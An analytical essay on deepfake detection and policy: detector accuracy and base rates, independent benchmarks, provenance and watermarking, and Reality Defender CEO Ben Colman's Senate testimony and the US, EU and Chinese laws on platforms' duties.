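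How far a client can trust an alert depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the detector checks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items, and a client runs 100,000 items through it.

| | 1 item in 1,000 is fake | 1 item in 10 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 95 of 100 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| Genuine items wrongly flagged | 4,995 of 99,900 | 4,500 of 90,000 |
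| Share of alerts that are correct | about 2% | about 68% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when fakes are rare, its small error rate on genuine items produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Accuracy claims, such as the 98% that Zohaib Ahmed quoted to the senators for Resemble AI's detector, are therefore hard to use on their own.

The same arithmetic applies to a single score. If developers tune a model on a collection that is half fake, a score of 95 means that 95% of the files with that score were fake. On a phone line where one caller in a thousand is fake, only about 2% of callers with that score would be fake. A client who takes "95 percent confident" literally could badly mistreat its customers.

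The remedy is to treat the detector's result as what Colman calls "one signal among many". Suppose the bank also checks whether the caller wants to send money to a new account, and that 95% of fraudsters and 5% of genuine customers do. If the two signs are independent, about 90 fakes and 250 genuine callers will show both, so just over a quarter of those alerts will be correct. That is enough to justify a callback, but hardly enough to accuse anyone.

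Reality Defender's bank client had about 960 alerts in total. A 5% false positive rate would have produced about 85,000 false alerts, so the actual rate is far lower, unless staff removed mistakes before the alerts were counted. But any detector can produce fewer false alerts by raising the score needed to trigger one. This also makes it miss more fakes, and the company's case study includes no figure for missed fakes.

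### Independent tests

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector at around 99% on standard research datasets but 80–81% on fakes gathered from the internet.

The best-known test on real-world material is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which used video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so a detector that starts near 100% and loses half is barely better than guessing.

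Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. The best scored 82% on images, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). The image set had 759 real pictures and 1,191 fakes, so a program that called everything fake would have scored 61%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines* also retuned a simple open-source model, which raised its score from 63% to 81%. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* suggests that commercial firms may owe their lead mainly to their choice of training data. If so, a firm has to keep collecting the newest fakes to stay ahead.

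Commercial audio detectors looked particularly strong, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* attributes much of this to weaknesses in how it labelled the recordings. It also concluded that commercial detectors did not yet match human forensic analysts. Colman stresses that even experienced researchers struggle to spot fakes by looking or listening. That could be true without detectors being better than forensic analysts, because analysts have time and specialist tools that make the job much easier.

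Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, built a set of more than 500,000 deepfake images meant to resemble those encountered in identity checks. Fewer than half the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60%, and ordinary image compression could make the results significantly worse. Sumsub, which sells identity verification, hosts their code, so this test also has a commercial connection.

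Reality Defender's detector has done well in some independent testing. For *Fit for Purpose?*, a 2025 Purdue University study, Lin, Lin and colleagues collected 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, including genuine material that people had called fake. In a run on 15 September 2025, Reality Defender scored 93.5% accuracy and an AUC of 95.8%. The best academic and government detectors had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos.

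With so few items, chance alone could move Reality Defender's accuracy by three or four points either way. Most of the items were fake, so its accuracy could be high even if it often misjudged genuine ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that all the detectors had trouble with real political deepfakes, especially videos, and that simple alterations could make them give wrong results. Reality Defender still looks much better in their figures than the free tools a journalist or voter could use.

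*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors, including Reality Defender and four other commercial services, on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The commercial services had the best median performance, ahead of general-purpose AI models and open-source detectors. Some detectors of all three types were quite good at scoring fakes higher than genuine images, but their default threshold for calling an image fake was badly set. A customer using that default would get worse decisions than the AUC, which measures only the ranking, implied. With only 21 real images, one false alarm changes a detector's false positive rate by almost five percentage points, so the test is too small to establish how often any product flags genuine material as fake.

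Neither test covered cloned voices on a telephone line, the part of the business that Colman talks about most.

### The case for provenance in 2026

The base-rate problem is a good reason to want provenance as well. A watermark or valid signature almost never appears by accident, so it is convincing even when fakes are rare. The danger is that someone forges one deliberately, and preventing that requires better security.

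Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026), which summarises a longer report, makes the most careful case. It finds that people can verify a file's history with high confidence if a secure system signed the record of that history, or if an invisible watermark links the file to its signed record. The watermark helps recover the record if it goes missing. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has a stake in the answer, but the paper openly acknowledges that conventional offline cameras can't provide high confidence and that attackers may try to make real material look synthetic or the reverse.

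Provenance has also spread faster than Colman's company, Reality Defender, expected. The company had called it "practically impossible" to get every competing firm to opt in to a reliable standard. In May 2026 OpenAI said it would add Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT, alongside the Content Credentials it already used, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands verification tools as AI slop blurs digital trust*. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's Gemini assistant now checks files for both and that OpenAI has released its own verification tool. PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* reports that Anthropic, Apple and Canon are also building proof of origin into their products.

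Watermarking and labelling are still far from universal. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% supported C2PA-style labelling. As Colman has said all along, someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator without them.

Rijul Gupta gave the senators a more complete plan than Colman did. Gupta (2024), in *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, called metadata and watermarks important first steps but not sufficient alone. At the hearing he proposed combining them with a database of known fakes, AI detection, and "poisoning", which alters a photograph so that AI tools produce garbage from it. He compared these layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Colman agreed that no single solution is ever 100%.

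The layers work best when somebody compares them. Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image could have both a valid signed record that did not mention AI and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated, and that each could pass its own check. A joint check sorted all 3,500 of their test images correctly, although they had made the images themselves and knew which watermark to look for.

Viewers often see none of this information. Indicator, a publication about online deception, audited the platforms' labelling of AI content and found that they were far behind on their promises. Weatherbed reported that LinkedIn and TikTok still failed to tag such material reliably. Microsoft wants platforms to show provenance in the feed, where people are already looking. In February 2026, Instagram users had to find a small "AI info" label and open a menu to read it, and the label sometimes did not appear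 on the website.

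## Who does he think should stop deepfakes, and what laws has he urged?

Colman thinks the companies carrying a fake should stop it, and the person looking at it shouldn't have to judge whether it is real. In *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone*, he wrote that each of his roughly thirty staff had at some point doubted their own senses over a persuasive fake. He later added that the company's PhDs had judged at least one manipulated sample to be real in internal tests. Neither anecdote shows how often experts are wrong, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that. Even a very good judge could not check every post in a feed, which he calls "a daunting, exhausting, and unreasonable task".

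As Colman points out in his comparison with email, providers block viruses for people who know nothing about them, but no general US law requires this. They do it because customers would leave a service that kept infecting their computers. A social network has less reason to remove a sensational fake, which may keep people watching. Colman made much the same point when he told the senators that the most extreme material spreads furthest, and that is a better argument for regulation than the comparison with email.

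Colman doubts that asking users to label their own deepfakes will work. In *Why TikTok's New Deepfake Policy Falls Short*, he likened it to asking criminals to disclose their crimes, and Reality Defender complained in its written statement to the Senate that users faced no penalty for leaving the label off. But at the hearing he praised Google, where he once worked, for requiring uploaders to declare AI content and threatening to close the accounts of those who lied, though the threat makes a difference only if Google can detect the lie.

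Colman does want some people to practise spotting fakes. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about public education, he said the only thing that works for bank employees is to try to scam them repeatedly over weeks and months, then show them what happened. He suggested that governments could do something similar for the public. This is compatible with his wider view if the training is a backup, and he told Help Net Security that training was important but not "the end-all, be-all". A finance worker who approves transfers can reasonably learn to be suspicious of urgent calls.

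### From a warning to a fine

In 2024, Colman called on platforms to warn viewers when an item may be fake, scan everything on upload, and remove dangerous deepfakes. He also wanted penalties for people who make malicious deepfakes and for platforms that fail to stop them.

He was much tougher in his prepared texts than under questioning. His written statement urged Congress to mandate "the removal and expulsion" of dangerous deepfakes with "complete and total urgency". His opening remarks repeated the demand for removal and called for penalties that varied with the severity of the offence, as he said Minnesota's did. But in his answers to senators, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called a warning the "bare minimum" and told Hirono that this did not mean blocking anything. He told Senator Josh Hawley that scanning would be "just another check" in a process platforms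 already ran. Near the end he asked for "baby steps".

He may have offered the mild version because Congress could pass it before November. But it conflicts with his main principle. His written statement objected to leaving the matter as "yet another chore and decision for the average American", and a label saying that a video may be fake leaves the viewer with that decision. He also never defined a "dangerous" deepfake. Platforms would need a definition if they could be fined for failing to remove such deepfakes, though not if they only had to add warning labels.

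### Must platforms already scan for child abuse images?

Colman told Hawley that YouTube checks uploads for violence, underage imagery and the latest Drake song "because of regulations", and that platforms are "required to scan for underage imagery".

This misdescribed federal law. A platform that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the same statute explicitly does not require anyone to search for it. Lawmakers have a practical reason to keep searches voluntary. If the government required them, courts might treat the platform as an agent of the police, and defendants could try to have the evidence thrown out as the product of a warrantless search.

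Copyright law is similar. It protects a platform from lawsuits if the platform removes infringing material when the owner complains, even if it doesn't monitor uploads. YouTube built its song-matching system, Content ID, voluntarily, though under heavy pressure from copyright owners. So Colman was asking for a duty that Congress had not imposed even for CSAM.

Deepfake detection also differs technically from most CSAM scanning, which compares an upload with a database of digital fingerprints from images that people have already confirmed as abuse. A match is therefore strong evidence. Colman later told Help Net Security that deepfakes have "no known databases" and that building them would be futile. A platform would have to rely on a detector's estimates, some of which would be false positives.

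"Futile" goes too far, though. A database can't recognise a new fake, but it can find copies of one that somebody has already confirmed, and most posts of a viral fake are copies. The layered plan that Gupta gave the senators included such a database. He also pointed out that teenagers share fake nudes of classmates on services such as WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it can't scan it.

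Hawley objected more bluntly that Facebook and Instagram were overrun with real CSAM despite the checks Colman admired, and said that only the fear of a billion-dollar jury verdict would change their behaviour. *To Solve the Deepfake Problem*, a 2025 Scientific American editorial, gives some evidence for this. It describes researchers who posted 50 nude deepfakes on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright and none of the others. Legal liability got those images removed without any duty to scan for them, although somebody had to find and report them first.

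### The bill he endorsed

Colman endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar sponsored with Hawley and others. He wrote that it would have "tangible consequences" for people who use deepfakes to disrupt democracy and for the platforms that spread them.

The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), which was before the U.S. Senate when he testified, barely addresses platforms. It would bar any "person, political committee, or other entity" from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media of a federal candidate with intent to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution and could sue for damages, but would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Satire, parody and news reports that point out the fakery would be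 exempt.

A platform might count as an "other entity", but a platform that hosts millions of posts seldom knows that a particular video is deceptive, and rarely intends it to influence an election. The bill does not require platforms to scan posts, and it does not fine them for failing to remove anything. At most, a candidate who won a court order could show it to the platform. Klobuchar argued that platforms would find it easier to take fakes down if they could point to a clear federal law. That effect is much weaker than the one Colman described.

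The bill would also not cover the attack he warned about most vividly, a live call in the faked voice of a voter's husband or boss. It applies to media that depict a candidate or form part of a message promoting or attacking one, and a fake call from a boss summoning someone to the office would do neither. It would probably have applied to the fake Biden call and to the Paxton campaign's realistic video of James Talarico. The people behind the ad in which Talarico sang in a dress would have claimed it was parody, and would have had a good chance of succeeding.

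The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill on 15 May 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Klobuchar introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), which drops a clause treating every violation as defamation and still does not require scanning. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists its referral to the Rules Committee and no amendments. A House version followed in September 2025. Unless Congress passes them, both will lapse in early January 2027.

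### The letter to the Federal Election Commission

Reality Defender had already proposed more drastic measures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law and in 2023 invited comments on whether to write rules for AI in campaign ads. In *An Open Letter to the Federal Election Commission*, the company urged the FEC to scan "all political materials by all parties and all prospective candidates", and to back this up with fines and removal. The company credits the letter to its team, not to Colman.

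The letter offered Reality Defender's own software, promising that it could solve the problem for the FEC "today, tomorrow, and always". The writer added, "I do not write this as a mere business proposal". Colman has described a detector's score as one signal among many. That claim is far more modest, and it is hard to reconcile with a system in which a federal agency checks every campaign's speech and punishes what the software flags.

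The FEC did none of this. In September 2024 it declined to write new rules and instead issued an interpretation that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting another candidate or party applies regardless of the technology used. The ban's main provision covers only candidates and their agents, and only statements on a matter "damaging" to the other side. In July 2026 two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would extend the ban to AI content and drop the word "damaging", according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). This bill, too, applies to the people who make the ads and not to platforms.

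### What the law requires in late 2026

| Measure | Status | Duty on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | Remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| NO FAKES Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Remove unauthorised replicas of a person's voice or likeness |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed by the Senate in January 2026 | None; victims could sue the people responsible |
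| California's 2024 election law for platforms | Struck down in August 2025 | Find deceptive election content, then block or label it |
| EU AI Act | Labelling duty due from August 2026 | None directly; it falls on those who make and use AI tools |

Only one American law in the table, from California, came close to Colman's demand for scanning. It required large platforms to use the best available techniques to identify deceptive election content. X sued, and a federal judge struck the law down, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He also struck down a companion law, which restricted people who distribute such content, for violating the First Amendment.

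The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the closest thing Colman has had to a success. In May 2025 it made publishing non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes, a federal crime. Colman had complained at the hearing that boys who made fake nudes of classmates faced suspension but not arrest. The Act also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process and requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. But victims must first find and report the image, a burden Colman wants to lift, and the Act doesn't address deepfakes used in fraud or elections.

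The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims, so the Act avoids the obstacle that defeated California. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised deepfakes could owe up to $750,000 per work. Colman asked for this kind of penalty. TikTok and YouTube support the bill. However, Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass a bill letting people sue over deepfakes. That bill was almost certainly the NO FAKES Act.

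About 30 states now have laws on deceptive AI in campaigns, by IANS's count, up from the eleven Klobuchar mentioned in 2024. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, finds no consensus among them and no federal rules. Minnesota's law, which Colman cited as a model, makes it a crime to spread some election deepfakes shortly before a vote. A federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025, on largely procedural grounds, and X later brought its own challenge, but neither step settled whether the law is constitutional.

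Colman told Hirono that foreign rules were "absolutely" applicable to the United States, and named the European Commission and China among those already taking the first step of marking possible fakes. The EU's AI Act relies on provenance, requiring companies that make generators to mark their output in machine-readable form and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The European Commission has proposed giving the makers of existing generators more time to comply. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from manipulated media, but forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts. A law requiring platforms to scan every upload would be hard to reconcile with that ban.

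China's rules come closest to his "bare minimum". Since September 2025, Chinese platforms have had to check uploads for AI labels and mark content as suspected AI if they find other signs that AI generated it. Gupta had warned the senators against copying China's approach to regulation because of how state control affects the public.

Congress is still relying on persuasion. Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, senior Democrats wrote to technology companies urging stronger safeguards against deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). Colman had predicted that bipartisan legislation "focused on proactive protection" would appear in 2026. NO FAKES is bipartisan, but it relies mainly on removing fakes already online.

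### Free speech and wrongful removal

A coalition letter in TechFreedom's *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) called Klobuchar's bill a "sweeping, content-based prohibition of core political speech". This objection is serious because American courts protect even false political speech more strongly than product advertising. Writing for the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski and Blackburn argue in *Testimony* (2024) that the bill could cover a fundraising email that smooths a candidate's wrinkles or an ad that adds an American flag. They also fear that candidates would sue to silence bloggers and small organisations.

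The wrinkles and the flag are weak examples, because the bill applies only if a reasonable person would get a "fundamentally different" impression of what somebody said or did, or would believe something happened that never did. The fear of lawsuits is better founded. A candidate could sue a critic weeks before a vote, and the critic might delete a lawful video because fighting would cost too much. The bill lets the winning side recover its legal fees, but only after the election.

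Satire is harder to handle under Colman's proposal than under the bill. In 2024 Elon Musk reposted a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. Its creator, Christopher Kohls, had labelled it a parody, but Musk left out the label. Kohls was later among those who sued California. A judge can consider how viewers would understand each version, but a detector that examines only the audio would give both the same score, because it measures whether AI made the voice, not whether people are likely to believe it.

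That problem affects even warning labels. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) followed an imaginary campaign ad through production and found AI at almost every stage, from the camera's focus to the removal of background noise. If every use of AI required a notice, nearly every ad would carry one and viewers would learn to ignore it. Chilson prefers rules against deception that apply to any technology, such as defamation law. Colman could reply that a defamation case takes far longer than a campaign. He could also limit labels to realistic scenes that never took place, but someone would still have to determine which scenes were real.

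Mandatory removal with fines carries the greatest risk of mistakes. A platform that pays up to $750,000 for leaving a fake online, but little or nothing for deleting a genuine video, will delete when in doubt. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, made this objection to NO FAKES in June. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets users contest a removal, though Bos called that procedure unworkable. Colman recognised the danger of mistakes when he criticised TikTok for relying on users' reports, which he said would bring "a storm of false positives and negatives". He didn't apply the point to automated scanning, which would also produce many false alerts because few of the items scanned would be fake.

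I therefore think his mildest demand is the easiest to defend, even though it conflicts with his principle. A mistaken warning does some harm to an honest uploader, but people can still watch the video and argue about it.

### "To require the platforms themselves to use us"

Colman told Hawley that people on the panel could already solve the problem, and then said, "We need regulations to require the platforms themselves to use us". By "us" he seems to have meant detection companies in general, but he was still asking Congress to make some of the world's richest companies buy a product he sells.

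This doesn't make him wrong about the burden on users, since Hawley and Klobuchar had independently reached the same view. A mandate also wouldn't necessarily enrich Reality Defender, because Google or Meta could build their own detectors. But his commercial interest shows in his failure to propose a minimum accuracy, independent testing, a limit on false positives or an appeal for people whose genuine videos a detector flags. A law that required platforms to meet a published standard by whatever method they chose would serve the public purpose he describes without guaranteeing any company a sale.
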